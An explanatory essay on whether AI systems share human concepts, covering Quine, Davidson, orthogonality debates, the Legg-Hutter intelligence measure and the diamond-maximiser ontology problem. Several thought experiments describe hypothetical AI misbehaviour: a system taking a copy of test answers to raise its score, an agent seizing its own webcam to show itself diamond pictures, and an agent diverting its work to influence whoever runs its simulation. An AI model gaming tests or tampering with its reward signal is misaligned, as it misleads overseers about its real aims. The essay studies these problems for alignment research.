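# Whether an AI's concepts match ours, and the risk of misreading what it pursues

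## What it means for two minds to share a concept

People usually explain what an artificial intelligence (AI) system is doing in the words they use about each other. They say that a chess program wants to protect its king, that a chatbot believes Paris is in France, or that a research agent is trying to finish its task. These descriptions are short and often predict the system's behavior well, but they assume that it divides the world into kings, cities and tasks in roughly the way people do. A modern neural network learns most of its distinctions during training rather than having engineers write them in, and nothing guarantees that they match human ones.

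The difference matters because a system can only pursue what its model of the world contains. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), illustrates this with a machine built to maximise the number of paperclips. Something in the machine's model has to represent paperclips. If that representation covers a slightly different set of objects than our concept does, the machine will fill the world with those objects.

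If someone says an AI system "wants to become more intelligent", as some writers expect of advanced AI in general, the claim is true only if something in the system distinguishes intelligence from related things, such as speed, memory, good test scores and the approval of the people running the tests. The system must also draw the distinction where the speaker does, and its choices must depend on it. A system can become more intelligent, and even keep choosing things that make it so, without wanting to, just as a child who eats what is on the plate grows taller without wanting to be tall. Any of these conditions can fail even when the claim fits everything the system has done so far.

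A concept is a distinction that a mind or system represents and uses to predict, reason or choose. Philosophers dispute what concepts are, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main views, on which they are mental representations, abilities or abstract meanings. The definition here is closest to the first, which is the usual view in cognitive science. The extension of a concept is the set of things or situations it applies to, so the extension of "dog" is all dogs. An agent's ontology is the full set of concepts it uses to model the world, and two agents have an ontology mismatch when their concepts do not correspond one to one. A translation is a rule that takes a statement or goal in one ontology to its counterpart in another. Whether such a rule exists is partly a mathematical question.

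*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) gives an example of a mismatch. Lifespans in a community are falling and nobody knows why, so researchers feed medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic logs into a data-mining system. It finds a crucial factor and identifies instances of it: certain hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds, a recent high-pressure system. The factor may be real and the predictions good, yet English has no word or phrase for what those things have in common.

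The last term, attributed aim, is the goal or drive that observers ascribe to a system, as opposed to whatever actually steers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer. It makes sense to say that the computer thinks it should get its queen out early, and this description predicts its play, but reading the program shows that it contains no representation with that content.

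### Three grades of match

Two concepts can match more or less closely, and much confusion arises because people mistake evidence of a loose match for evidence of a close one.

In the loosest sense, two minds share a concept if they agree on ordinary cases. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine showed how such agreement can fail in *Word and Object* (1960), using an old American five-cent coin with an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. Collectors could call it an Indian nickel or a buffalo nickel, and the two names apply to the same normal coins. Now suppose that a forger makes a coin with the head on the front and a different design on the back. A novice may conclude that there are two kinds of Indian nickel, while an expert concludes that the coin is a fake. The novice had never seen a coin that separated the two names and sincerely believed that they covered the same coins,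 but was already disposed to apply them differently to a coin like this one.

A stricter grade is agreement on all cases, including those nobody has met. For the expert, the two names would apply to the same coins in every possible case. No finite set of familiar examples can establish this agreement by itself, because the novice and the expert would give identical answers on every genuine nickel ever minted.

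The strictest grade is agreement in role, where two concepts cover the same things and are used in the same way in reasoning and choice. "Triangle with equal sides" and "triangle with equal angles" cover the same triangles, but a student who has not learned the theorem will reason differently with each. People can also use the same classification to make different choices. A forager and a poisoner may agree completely on which mushrooms are deadly and which are harmless, but it would be a bad mistake to infer that they want the same ones.

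### Three questions about an attributed aim

The mushroom case shows why "does the AI have our concept?" is too coarse a question. It needs splitting:

1. Does the system represent the human concept, and to which grade does the match hold?
2. Does the system's aim run through that concept, so that a change in what the system takes to fall under it would change what the system pursues?
3. What would an observer who accepted the human description wrongly conclude or predict?

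Answering "yes" to the first question doesn't settle the second. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers sorts theories of mental content by whether they rely on information or on use. Information concerns what brings a state about, so a unit in a network that fires when cats appear carries information about cats. Use concerns the state's effects, so if strengthening the unit makes the system talk about cats or seek them out, that is also evidence that the unit stands for cats.

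Kenneth Li and colleagues gathered both kinds of evidence in a 2023 experiment that Chalmers discusses. They trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained a simple second program, called a probe, to read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. The probe could detect whether a black piece stood on a given square. When the researchers altered the activity to encode a white piece there instead, the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the network represents the position and relies on it, but no evidence about the network's goals. Chalmers notes that probes apply to states that resemble beliefs, and that it is not obvious how to extend them to goals.

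A person can also be a flatterer without having the concept of flattery. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found an internal feature of the model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic, meaning that it flatters or gives in to the user. Chalmers argues that this feature may likewise mark a trait of the model rather than a concept it holds, let alone a goal. An observer who said the model was trying to be sycophantic could therefore be wrong.

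### Quine's rabbit

Quine explored how much an observer could settle from behaviour alone by imagining a linguist who meets speakers of a completely unknown language, without an interpreter or dictionary. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess and tests it by asking "Gavagai?" in various circumstances and noting whether the speaker agrees. The linguist also has to guess which sounds mean yes and no. The speaker agrees when there is a rabbit and disagrees otherwise, so the guess seems well supported.

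But a speaker would give the same answers if "gavagai" applied to brief temporal stages of rabbits, or to rabbit parts still attached to the rabbit, because these are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing does not help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a momentary stage of it. Asking "is this the same gavagai as that one?" would help if the linguist already knew the local expression for "same". But that expression needs translating too, and the linguist can always translate it in a way that preserves the rabbit-part reading. Quine concluded that rival translation manuals for a whole language could each fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and yet be incompatible with each other, a thesis known as the indeterminacy of translation.

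The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that, for Quine, there is no fact about which translation is right. This is a stronger thesis than the claim that the right translation is hard to find.

For anyone worried about what an AI will do, though, Quine's rabbit example is reassuring in one respect. His rival translations never lead to different behaviour, so a hunter who asks for a gavagai gets the same animal under any of them. The dangerous interpretations are those that agree on everything seen so far but disagree later, as the novice's two names for the nickel do.

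### Davidson's charity, and its price

People do understand each other, so something must narrow the possible readings of what they say. Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that listeners narrow them by assuming that speakers share most of their beliefs. Suppose a ketch sails by and a companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both are two-masted boats, which differ in where the smaller mast stands.) The companion may have misjudged the boat, but if the light is good and the view clear, it is more likely that the companion uses "yawl" for what others call a ketch. The remark depends on both what the speaker means by the word and what the speaker believes, and the listener hears only the remark. The listener can work out one by holding the other fixed. So the listener assumes that the speaker mostly believes what the listener takes to be true, and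 works out the meanings from there.

This is the principle of charity, which despite its name has nothing to do with kindness. "Charity is forced on us," Davidson wrote, because interpretation cannot begin without it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes an interpreter who imagines being in the speaker's place, ascribes the beliefs that would be reasonable there, and allows for errors that the speaker's history explains. Davidson accepted that several incompatible readings would remain even then, but he rejected Quine's conclusion that there are therefore no meanings at all.

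Davidson concluded from the principle of charity that nobody could ever be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from their own. If he was right, it makes little sense to talk of a thoroughly alien AI. Yet he allowed that one language may have a predicate whose extension no predicate of another language matches, so long as the two languages have enough in common for the gap to be noticed. Even a local gap can cause trouble. Cappelen and Dever consider a rule that forbids an AI to injure human beings or let them come to harm. The rule, as people mean it, requires the system to have the concepts of injury and harm. If the system shared all its makers' concepts except those two, they could talk with it easily, but it would be unsafe to give it instructions.

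Cappelen and Dever also doubt that charity will always let us interpret a machine. We might recognise that it sorts things into categories but find that none of our categories sorts them the same way, as with the patients, birds and weather. Charity also works by ascribing beliefs and desires, and familiar AI systems may have nothing like desires. This second doubt applies better to an image classifier than to the agents that now plan and carry out long tasks. For those agents, according to the conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), questions about what the system takes to be true and what it aims at seem central to safety.

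The most serious problem with charity is that it can hide its own failures. Quine pointed out that when the linguist concludes from the speaker's answers that a gavagai is a whole rabbit, the linguist assumes the speaker is enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. Between human beings that is a reasonable assumption, since they share bodies, needs and an upbringing among the same middle-sized objects. An interpreter of a machine makes the same assumption with less justification, and receives equally fluent agreement. Cappelen and Dever warn that when a credit-scoring system prints "Lucie is high risk", the English words do not show, without further argument, that the output means what an English speaker would mean by it.

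The case for assuming that an AI shares our concepts is weaker for some concepts than for others. Language models learn from human writing, and learning a language may bring with it much of its speakers' ontology. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* plausibly suggests that once a system can reliably identify dogs or chairs, greater ability need not pull its concept away from ours, because there may be no better way to identify a dog than by the features people use. But humans have replaced their concepts in physics and mathematics several times since ancient Greece, and a more capable system would have reason to keep replacing them. On this view, it is reasonable to assume that a system shares our concepts of everyday objects but risky to assume that it shares our theoretical concepts, and "intelligence" seems closer to the theoretical kind.

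### One hundred cases and one more

People can observe an AI system carefully and still be wrong about its aim, as an invented example shows. A company gives a system 100 choices between two options. Each time, one option, such as more memory or a better set of training problems, raises both the system's general ability and its score on the company's intelligence test, and the other raises neither. The system always takes the useful option. Its 101st choice is between training in a subject the test leaves out and a copy of the test's answers.

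| Occasion | If the aim is intelligence | If the aim is a high test score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | takes the useful option | takes the useful option |
| 101 | takes the training | takes the answers |

Let *A* be the hypothesis that the system aims at intelligence and *B* the hypothesis that it aims at high scores. Allow for the odd slip, so that each hypothesis gives its predicted choice a probability of 0.99. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two after the 100 observations *D* are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that each gave to what happened:

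$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \left(\frac{0.99}{0.99}\right)^{100} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

An observer who began by thinking *A* nine times as likely as *B* still thinks so, and would continue to after 10,000 more observations of the same kind. But the 101st choice shifts the odds by a factor of 99 toward either *A* or *B*.

The 100 observations feel like strong support for *A* because they strongly favour *A* over random choice. If the system had been choosing by the toss of a coin, each choice would have had a probability of 0.5, so the observations favour *A* over that hypothesis by a factor of (0.99/0.5)¹⁰⁰, or more than 10²⁹. The observer rightly becomes certain that the system is pursuing something, but then mistakes this for certainty about *A*, the one candidate that came to mind. The observations support *B* equally well, as they do any other aim that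 fits the same choices, including aims for which no human language has a word.

Because the data don't distinguish *A* from *B*, the choice between them depends on the odds the observer started with, and charity shapes those odds. "It wants to become more intelligent" is easy to say and is what a person in the system's place might want, so the observer may never consider the rival. The surest remedy is to stage occasion 101 deliberately, before it arises in real use, but someone has to think of the rival first. Such a situation is out of distribution, meaning unlike those in which people trained or observed the system, and a situation can differ from those in endlessly many ways.

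Another remedy is to examine the system's internal states. Quine's linguist had only behaviour to go on. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis restated the task as working out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts about them, which nobody has for a human being. Chalmers points out that researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about an AI system, and can also test what it would do under altered conditions. In the example, they could search for an internal state that tracks the test score, change it, and see whether the system's choices change accordingly. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* cautions that even full knowledge of behaviour and internal organisation may fit several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires. For someone deciding whether to trust the system, this ambiguity matters only where those sets predict different choices.

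## Intelligence as the supposed aim of an advanced AI

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to end up pursuing intelligence for its own sake, whatever their makers trained them to do. They are arguing against the orthogonality thesis, on which much thinking about AI risk relies. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The standard illustration is a paperclip maximiser, an AI far more intelligent than any human whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

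In its weak form, the thesis is only that a superintelligent machine with a strange or petty goal could exist somewhere among all possible designs. The strong form adds that such a goal makes the machine no harder to build. Worries about AI can start from a more modest claim than either. The 2025 paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* takes the thesis to mean roughly that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or any other particular thing.

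*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that intelligence and values are never so cleanly separate. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. If the same holds for AI, whatever a system's training rewarded will shape its intelligence. That would make some combinations of intelligence and goal more likely than others, though we can't tell from this argument which ones.

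### From means to end

The philosopher Nick Land argues that nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating things that were useful as means. Eating, for instance, keeps an animal alive, and people now also eat for pleasure. Intelligence improves every other means, so Land expects advanced minds to converge on it as an end. He calls the desire for intelligence the will to think.

Land defends the will to think with a thought experiment. In an older version, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he opposes killing now. Land's pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but might also change his values in ways he could not foresee before taking it. Land thinks refusal is self-defeating, because anyone who reasons about the choice already trusts thought to settle it. Critics answer that Gandhi has other options, such as looking for a safer pill or first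 working out what it would mean to preserve his values. A parent can also rely on thought to protect a child without valuing thought more than the child.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, bases its argument on competition. It accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence does not make a machine benevolent. But it argues that such a narrow goal would not last in a system that reflects on itself, rewrites itself and has rivals.

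The argument's first premise is that an agent represents its goal in its own ontology, which changes as the agent learns. A paperclip maximiser must therefore keep working out what counts as a paperclip under each new theory of matter. It must also keep pursuing paperclips after discovering that the goal was an accident of training, and reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. All this takes computation that rivals don't need if they value intelligence directly, so those rivals should win over many rounds of competition. The essay cites human history as partial evidence, since a primate's cravings for status and for exploring the next valley led to rockets and abstract mathematics.

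The essay's argument depends on how much computing power a machine would need to keep track of paperclips, but the essay doesn't estimate this. A machine that used a millionth of its computing power for the task would lose very little.

Such a machine would also look after its intelligence. Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that goal-seeking systems will tend to improve themselves unless something counteracts the tendency. Bostrom likewise argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because these are useful for so many purposes. Jessica Taylor, who has written at length about Land's ideas, thinks that a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser would agree on most priorities for something like a million years. Both would gather energy and build computers, and they would disagree only about how to use these in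 the distant future, so an observer would have to wait a very long time to see them choose differently.

The essay answers that competition tests an agent's motives as well as its behaviour, and that valuing intelligence for its own sake may hold up better under reflection and surprise than valuing it as a means to something else. The author considers lock-in the strongest objection. A system with a stupid goal might need to win only once, because it could then suppress all its rivals. The author replies that staying dominant would itself take constant hard thinking. That is probably true, but a machine can think hard in order to make paperclips. The essay also lists findings that would count against its argument, including capable models that keep their literal training targets through major changes of ontology, and agents with narrow goals that routinely beat agents optimising for intelligence.

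### Goals that shift with understanding

Taylor's view, the obliqueness thesis, lies between Bostrom's and Land's. Taylor argues that agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. Some parts of an agent mix the two and change as it thinks, but they need not change toward the same end point in every agent. For example, an animal whose brain is too simple for social life will not have a social animal's values, and one that cannot do mathematics will not care about elegant proofs. One of Taylor's reasons is that agents express goals in an ontology. When the ontology improves, an old goal may have no exact counterpart in the new one, as can happen when one theory of physics replaces another.

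If goals shift in this way, an agent may have a reason not to increase its intelligence, since a smarter version of it might abandon its current goals. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disagrees with Omohundro's view that AI systems will seek to improve themselves.

Obliqueness is also a problem for the selection argument, according to which tracking paperclips takes more resources as an agent's ontology changes. Intelligence is a concept too, and an agent that wants more of it has to work out what counts as more in each new ontology. The argument works only if intelligence is an exception, something that any mind would recognise in any ontology.

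### Thinking more or acting well

Online commenters on the essay disagreed about what intelligence was. One objected that all thinking uses energy, so selection works against detailed world models and long deliberation wherever something simpler will do. If the energy supply is fixed, the winners may be probes with just enough intelligence to copy themselves across space and consume what they find, which the commenter called locusts. Another answered that thinking also brings in energy, and that the species that thinks most has secured most of the energy available locally.

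The essay's author objected to how the first commenter used the word "intelligence", arguing that longer deliberation and a more detailed model are signs of intelligence only if they bring an agent closer to a goal. An intelligent agent can think hard when necessary but need not do so all the time.

This disagreement affects what the prediction means. If intelligence is the amount of thinking an agent does, a victory for the locusts would refute the prediction. If intelligence is whatever brings an agent closer to its goals, then locusts that consume a galaxy count as very intelligent, and "selection favours intelligence" is nearly true by definition.

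An exchange about ants in the essay's comments points to a more useful definition of intelligence, as the ability to cope with many environments, including new ones. One commenter noted that ants are enormously successful because they fit their surroundings, and suggested that simple agents in huge numbers might outcompete very smart ones. The reply was that humans could change the ants' environment more than the ants could adapt to. This definition gives the prediction substance, but someone still has to decide which environments count and how much. Another participant observed that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, since even mathematics offers more to learn in many directions.

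### Legg and Hutter's measure

The best-known attempt to settle the matter mathematically comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn the definition into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which can be any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
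- $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins after a correct guess.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
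- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum, is the agent's intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so the formula cannot count them all equally. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight, and each extra bit of description halves the weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

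The results often agree with common sense. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A simple program that records which actions have earned rewards scores higher.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the definition non-anthropocentric, meaning that it does not take humans as the standard. If that were right, "it wants to become more intelligent" could mean the same thing no matter who said it or which machine it described.

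Other researchers dispute parts of the formula. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments describable in 100 bits or fewer determine nearly the whole score, even though almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe.

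*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a rival definition that doesn't use goals. It rates a system highly if the system produces many independent outputs from a short description. A giant table of memorised answers would score badly by this standard but could score very well on Legg and Hutter's, which ignores an agent's internal workings.

### The choice of language

The complexity term has a deeper problem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, one instruction describes the game, while in another language the rules fill pages. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore assumes a reference machine, the computer whose language determines program length.

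For many purposes the choice of universal machine hardly matters, because any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other. Switching machines therefore adds at most the interpreter's length to the shortest program for anything. But the formula puts program length in an exponent, so a 10-bit interpreter can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the factor can differ between environments.

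An invented example shows the effect. Suppose only two environments matter, a maze and a code-breaking puzzle. In the first language, the maze takes 1 bit to describe and the puzzle takes 3, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. In the second language, the lengths and weights are swapped. Agent P earns the full reward of 1 in the maze and nothing in the puzzle, and agent Q does the opposite.

| Agent | Score in the first language | Score in the second language |
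|---|---|---|
| P (maze 1, puzzle 0) | 1/2 × 1 + 1/8 × 0 = 0.5 | 1/8 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.125 |
| Q (maze 0, puzzle 1) | 1/2 × 0 + 1/8 × 1 = 0.125 | 1/8 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 |

Speakers of the first language will call P four times as intelligent as Q, and speakers of the second will say the reverse, though neither group is mistaken.

A third hypothetical machine maximises intelligence as the first language measures it. It starts out earning 0.2 in each environment, then finds an upgrade that raises both to 0.4. Its score doubles from 0.125 to 0.25 in both languages, and speakers of both conclude that it wants to become more intelligent. It then gets the chance to turn itself into P, and takes it. This doubles its score again in the first language, to 0.5, but halves it in the second, to 0.125. Speakers of the second language will think that the machine has given up on intelligence, or that it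 only ever cared about mazes. But its aim has not changed. Their concept of intelligence agreed with the machine's on every all-round improvement and disagreed with it at the first trade-off.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines so long as the reference machine was simple, and they found that the order of their simplest agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved that with a suitable reference machine almost any agent can score near the top or bottom, and concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

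One of their proofs starts with the first action of any agent, however clever. They construct an environment in which that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the total weight. The agent now scores no more than 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already noted that, with the right reference machine, an agent's performance in any single environment can determine its score almost completely. For some reference machines, even a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

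Another proof concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible intelligence score when the score is calculated with its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter give AIXI a reference machine that makes one world very probable, in which departing from a fixed routine ends all reward forever. AIXI then follows the routine unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. As long as it follows the routine, that world looks exactly like an ordinary one, so nothing AIXI observes can correct the assumption. Its intelligence score can be close to the minimum when calculated with a different reference machine.

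Leike and Hutter call these contrived reference machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One attempt looked for a stable average over all universal machines, weighted by how easily they simulate one another, but no such average exists. Requiring a natural machine to have a short interpreter on some standard machine still leaves the standard machine to be chosen. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which studies prediction by the same methods, only partly answers the question of which machines are natural.

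A more practical suggestion is to agree on one machine as the standard. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues, again about prediction, that if everyone does this, it matters little which suitable machine they choose, and people can still write programs in any language they like. A shared standard would let researchers compare their results, but it would not make an AI system weigh abilities the same way. No real system could maximise Legg and Hutter's measure exactly, because no program can compute $K$. But any system that values general ability has to trade some abilities against others, and training may lead it to weigh them in a way that no person would choose.

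### A description in human terms

Perhaps none of this matters for safety, so long as people can predict what the system will do. A commenter gave this reply to another argument against the orthogonality thesis, one based on semiotics, the study of signs. According to that argument, a goal is a sign whose meaning depends on everything else the agent knows, so a more intelligent agent must represent its goal differently from a less intelligent one. The commenter answered that people need not adopt the agent's view of its goal. They can keep to a human point of view and ask which goal, in human words, best explains the agent's behaviour. Salib likewise allows readers to take his talk of AI goals and fears as metaphor, since sufficiently capable agents will act as if they had them.

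This reply is partly right. In the example of the two languages, speakers of the second can describe the machine's aim exactly. They write an interpreter for the first language, use it to work out that language's weights, and say that the machine maximises the score with those weights. But with a large neural network, the weights might depend on billions of parameters, and an exact description of that length would be useless to a human reader.

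Even where a short description exists, people have to find it, and everything the machine did before its last choice fitted the wrong description equally well. The commenter acknowledged that whether a game-playing program wants to win or wants to be near yellow pixels depends on what the observer assumes about agents. So safety requires a description that holds up in new situations, though it may not require the agent's own concepts. There is no particular reason to think "it wants intelligence" is that description.

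### Self-improvement without a concept of intelligence

Omohundro's argument raises another doubt about whether an advanced AI aims at intelligence, because an agent can improve itself without a concept of intelligence. For example, a chess program that can edit its own code might estimate how many games it would win with each possible edit and make the edit with the highest estimate. Over time it would acquire faster search, a better memory and more computing power. The program only needs to represent edits, games and wins to do this, though observers may well say that it wants to become more intelligent.

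This mistake would lead the observers to make wrong predictions. They would expect the program to accept an edit that made it much better at everything else but slightly worse at chess, and it would reject the edit. They would also expect it to keep improving after it had learned to play perfectly, but it would stop, because no further edit could win it another game.

Supporters of the selection argument could reply that the program is too simple, and that in a competitive world the means would eventually become an end. But according to the essay itself, evolution does not select for replication in the abstract. It selects whatever traits lead to replication in a particular environment, and the humans it produced invented birth control. Selection for intelligence might likewise produce separate drives, such as curiosity and an appetite for computing hardware, none of them a drive for intelligence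 itself. A system with those drives could keep collecting hardware long after additional hardware stopped making it more capable, much as people keep eating sugar they don't need.

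## A diamond-making agent that learns new physics

According to the selection argument, a paperclip maximiser would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip under each new theory of matter. The best-known thought experiment about this task uses diamonds. In *Diamond maximizer*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given an impossibly large computer to run it on. He chose diamond because its definition looks exact. People may disagree about whether a bent piece of wire is a paperclip, but the amount of diamond in the universe is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

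Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes two ways in which even this goal could go wrong. The programmers might not know what diamonds ultimately consist of. They could define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but quarks may be made of something else. Or they might know exactly what diamonds are and still be unable to identify what represents them in the agent's model of the world.

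### Looking for diamonds inside a prediction program

The second problem arises with AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. AIXI takes actions and receives observations and rewards. Its hypotheses about the world are all the computer programs that could predict those observations and rewards from its actions. It starts by giving shorter programs more weight, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. When observations arrive, it shifts weight to the programs that predicted them. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the programs by weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) stresses that no computer can do this calculation. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI's choices as limit-computable, meaning that a program's guesses could eventually settle on the right action, but nobody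 could tell when they had settled. A variant called AIXI-tl considers only programs below a certain length and running time, which makes the calculation finite but still enormous.

Suppose designers want AIXI-tl to maximise diamonds instead of reward. They need a rule that inspects each program and reports how many diamonds will exist after a given action. They know what the program's output means, because it must match the signal from AIXI's webcam, but the rest of the program can take any form. One program might contain a model of every atom in an unknown format. Another, in an example from Arbital, simulates a universe where an advanced civilisation evolves, and gets its predictions by inducing that civilisation to guess what the webcam will show. To count diamonds there, the rule would have to find the civilisation, decode its thoughts and look for a concept of diamond, which the civilisation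 might not have. No single rule can do this for every program.

The designers could instead reward AIXI for seeing pictures of diamonds, but it would then get the most reward by taking control of its own webcam and showing itself pictures. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) compares goals of this type to caring about one's perception of family and friends rather than about the people themselves. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a broad class of utility functions, which score each history of the agent's actions and observations by how good it is. A designer could score each history by the number of diamonds that probably exist given that history, but would again have to find diamonds in the model to work out that number.

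### An agent that believes only in atoms

Another approach is to specify in advance the language the agent uses to describe the world. Arbital describes a hypothetical case in which programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build an agent called AIXI-atomic, and each of its hypotheses is a simulated universe of indivisible atoms. Every atom has an element number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The agent measures the diamond in any future it considers by counting the atoms numbered 6 whose lists contain exactly four other atoms numbered 6. It takes the action with the highest expected count.

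Then experiments reveal the nucleus and quantum effects. Human physicists concluded that atoms have parts, but AIXI-atomic cannot, because all its hypotheses are universes of indivisible atoms. It comes to believe the simplest one that fits the results, in which a giant computer made of indivisible atoms simulates nuclear and quantum physics and sends the output to the agent's webcam. The agent now regards the gems around it as patterns in the computer's memory that contain no carbon, and it tries to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation.

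Arbital leaves open how the agent would behave, but an invented calculation shows that it might seem normal for a long time. Suppose the agent still gives a one-in-a-million probability to the hypothesis that its surroundings really are made of indivisible atoms and that some very complicated law explains the odd experiments. It can press 10³⁰ carbon atoms into diamond. These count only if that hypothesis is true, so they add 10²⁴ to the expected total. As long as the agent sees no way to affect the outer universe, this is the best it can do, so it keeps making diamonds. One day it thinks of a calculation that might cause the giant computer's owners to build new hardware out of diamond. It gives this a one-in-a-thousand chance of adding 10⁴⁰ atoms, an expected gain of 10³⁷, so it abandons its other work to try.

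The agent chose its actions by an exact concept, that of indivisible carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Nothing in our universe fits this concept, because carbon atoms can be divided. Until the agent learned this, it mistakenly believed that real diamonds fit, so it agreed with an observer about every gem, and the observer would say that its aim was to make diamond. The observer would expect better physics to make the agent a better diamond-maker, and might later conclude that it had broken down or lost interest in diamonds, although its aim had not changed.

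We could not tell from the agent's behaviour alone what had gone wrong. As Arbital points out, an agent that assigns zero probability to universes made of quarks acts exactly like one that believes in them but does not care what happens there.

### Rebinding the goal

A sensible agent would presumably decide, as chemists did, that carbon atoms had always contained nuclei with six protons, and would go on making the same gems. Arbital calls the search for a rule that produces this behavior the utility rebinding problem, because the utility function has to bind to a new model. The entry offers no candidate formula. Programmers today could build quantum physics into the agent's hypotheses from the start, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet find something more fundamental.

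The problem could also arise without any new physics. A realistic agent would think about wings, not every atom, when designing an aeroplane, and about atoms when doing chemistry. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about matter. A goal tied to one pattern of activity in a neural network could presumably lose its connection to diamonds in the same way after further training.

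Once the agent learns nuclear physics, it also faces the question of whether a crystal of carbon-14 is diamond, which it could not have asked in its old model. Most carbon atoms have six neutrons, but carbon-14 atoms have eight. They form the same chemical bonds, but they are heavier and decay into nitrogen over thousands of years. The crystal is diamond if carbon is anything with six protons, but not if carbon must also have six neutrons. Both definitions fit everything the agent used to believe about carbon, just as "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" fit every genuine coin. Learning more physics cannot settle the question, because an agent that knows everything about neutrons must still decide which crystals it cares about.

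Arbital compares this to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Then they learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees share some of these parts but have a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Someone could know these facts and still be unsure whether a chimpanzee is a person in the sense that matters morally. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions answers that question, perhaps without noticing.

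A commenter on the Arbital entry objected that the problem comes entirely from the choice of example. Diamond seems so easy to define that people are tempted to write a definition directly into the agent's model, which nobody thinks would work for a real goal. An agent that had learned what diamonds were could use the same learning process to work out what they are under a new theory. This is a good point about language models, which learn the word "carbon" from texts that also discuss protons and neutrons, but it does not settle cases like carbon-14 if nothing in the agent's training bears on them. The commenter did agree that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem.

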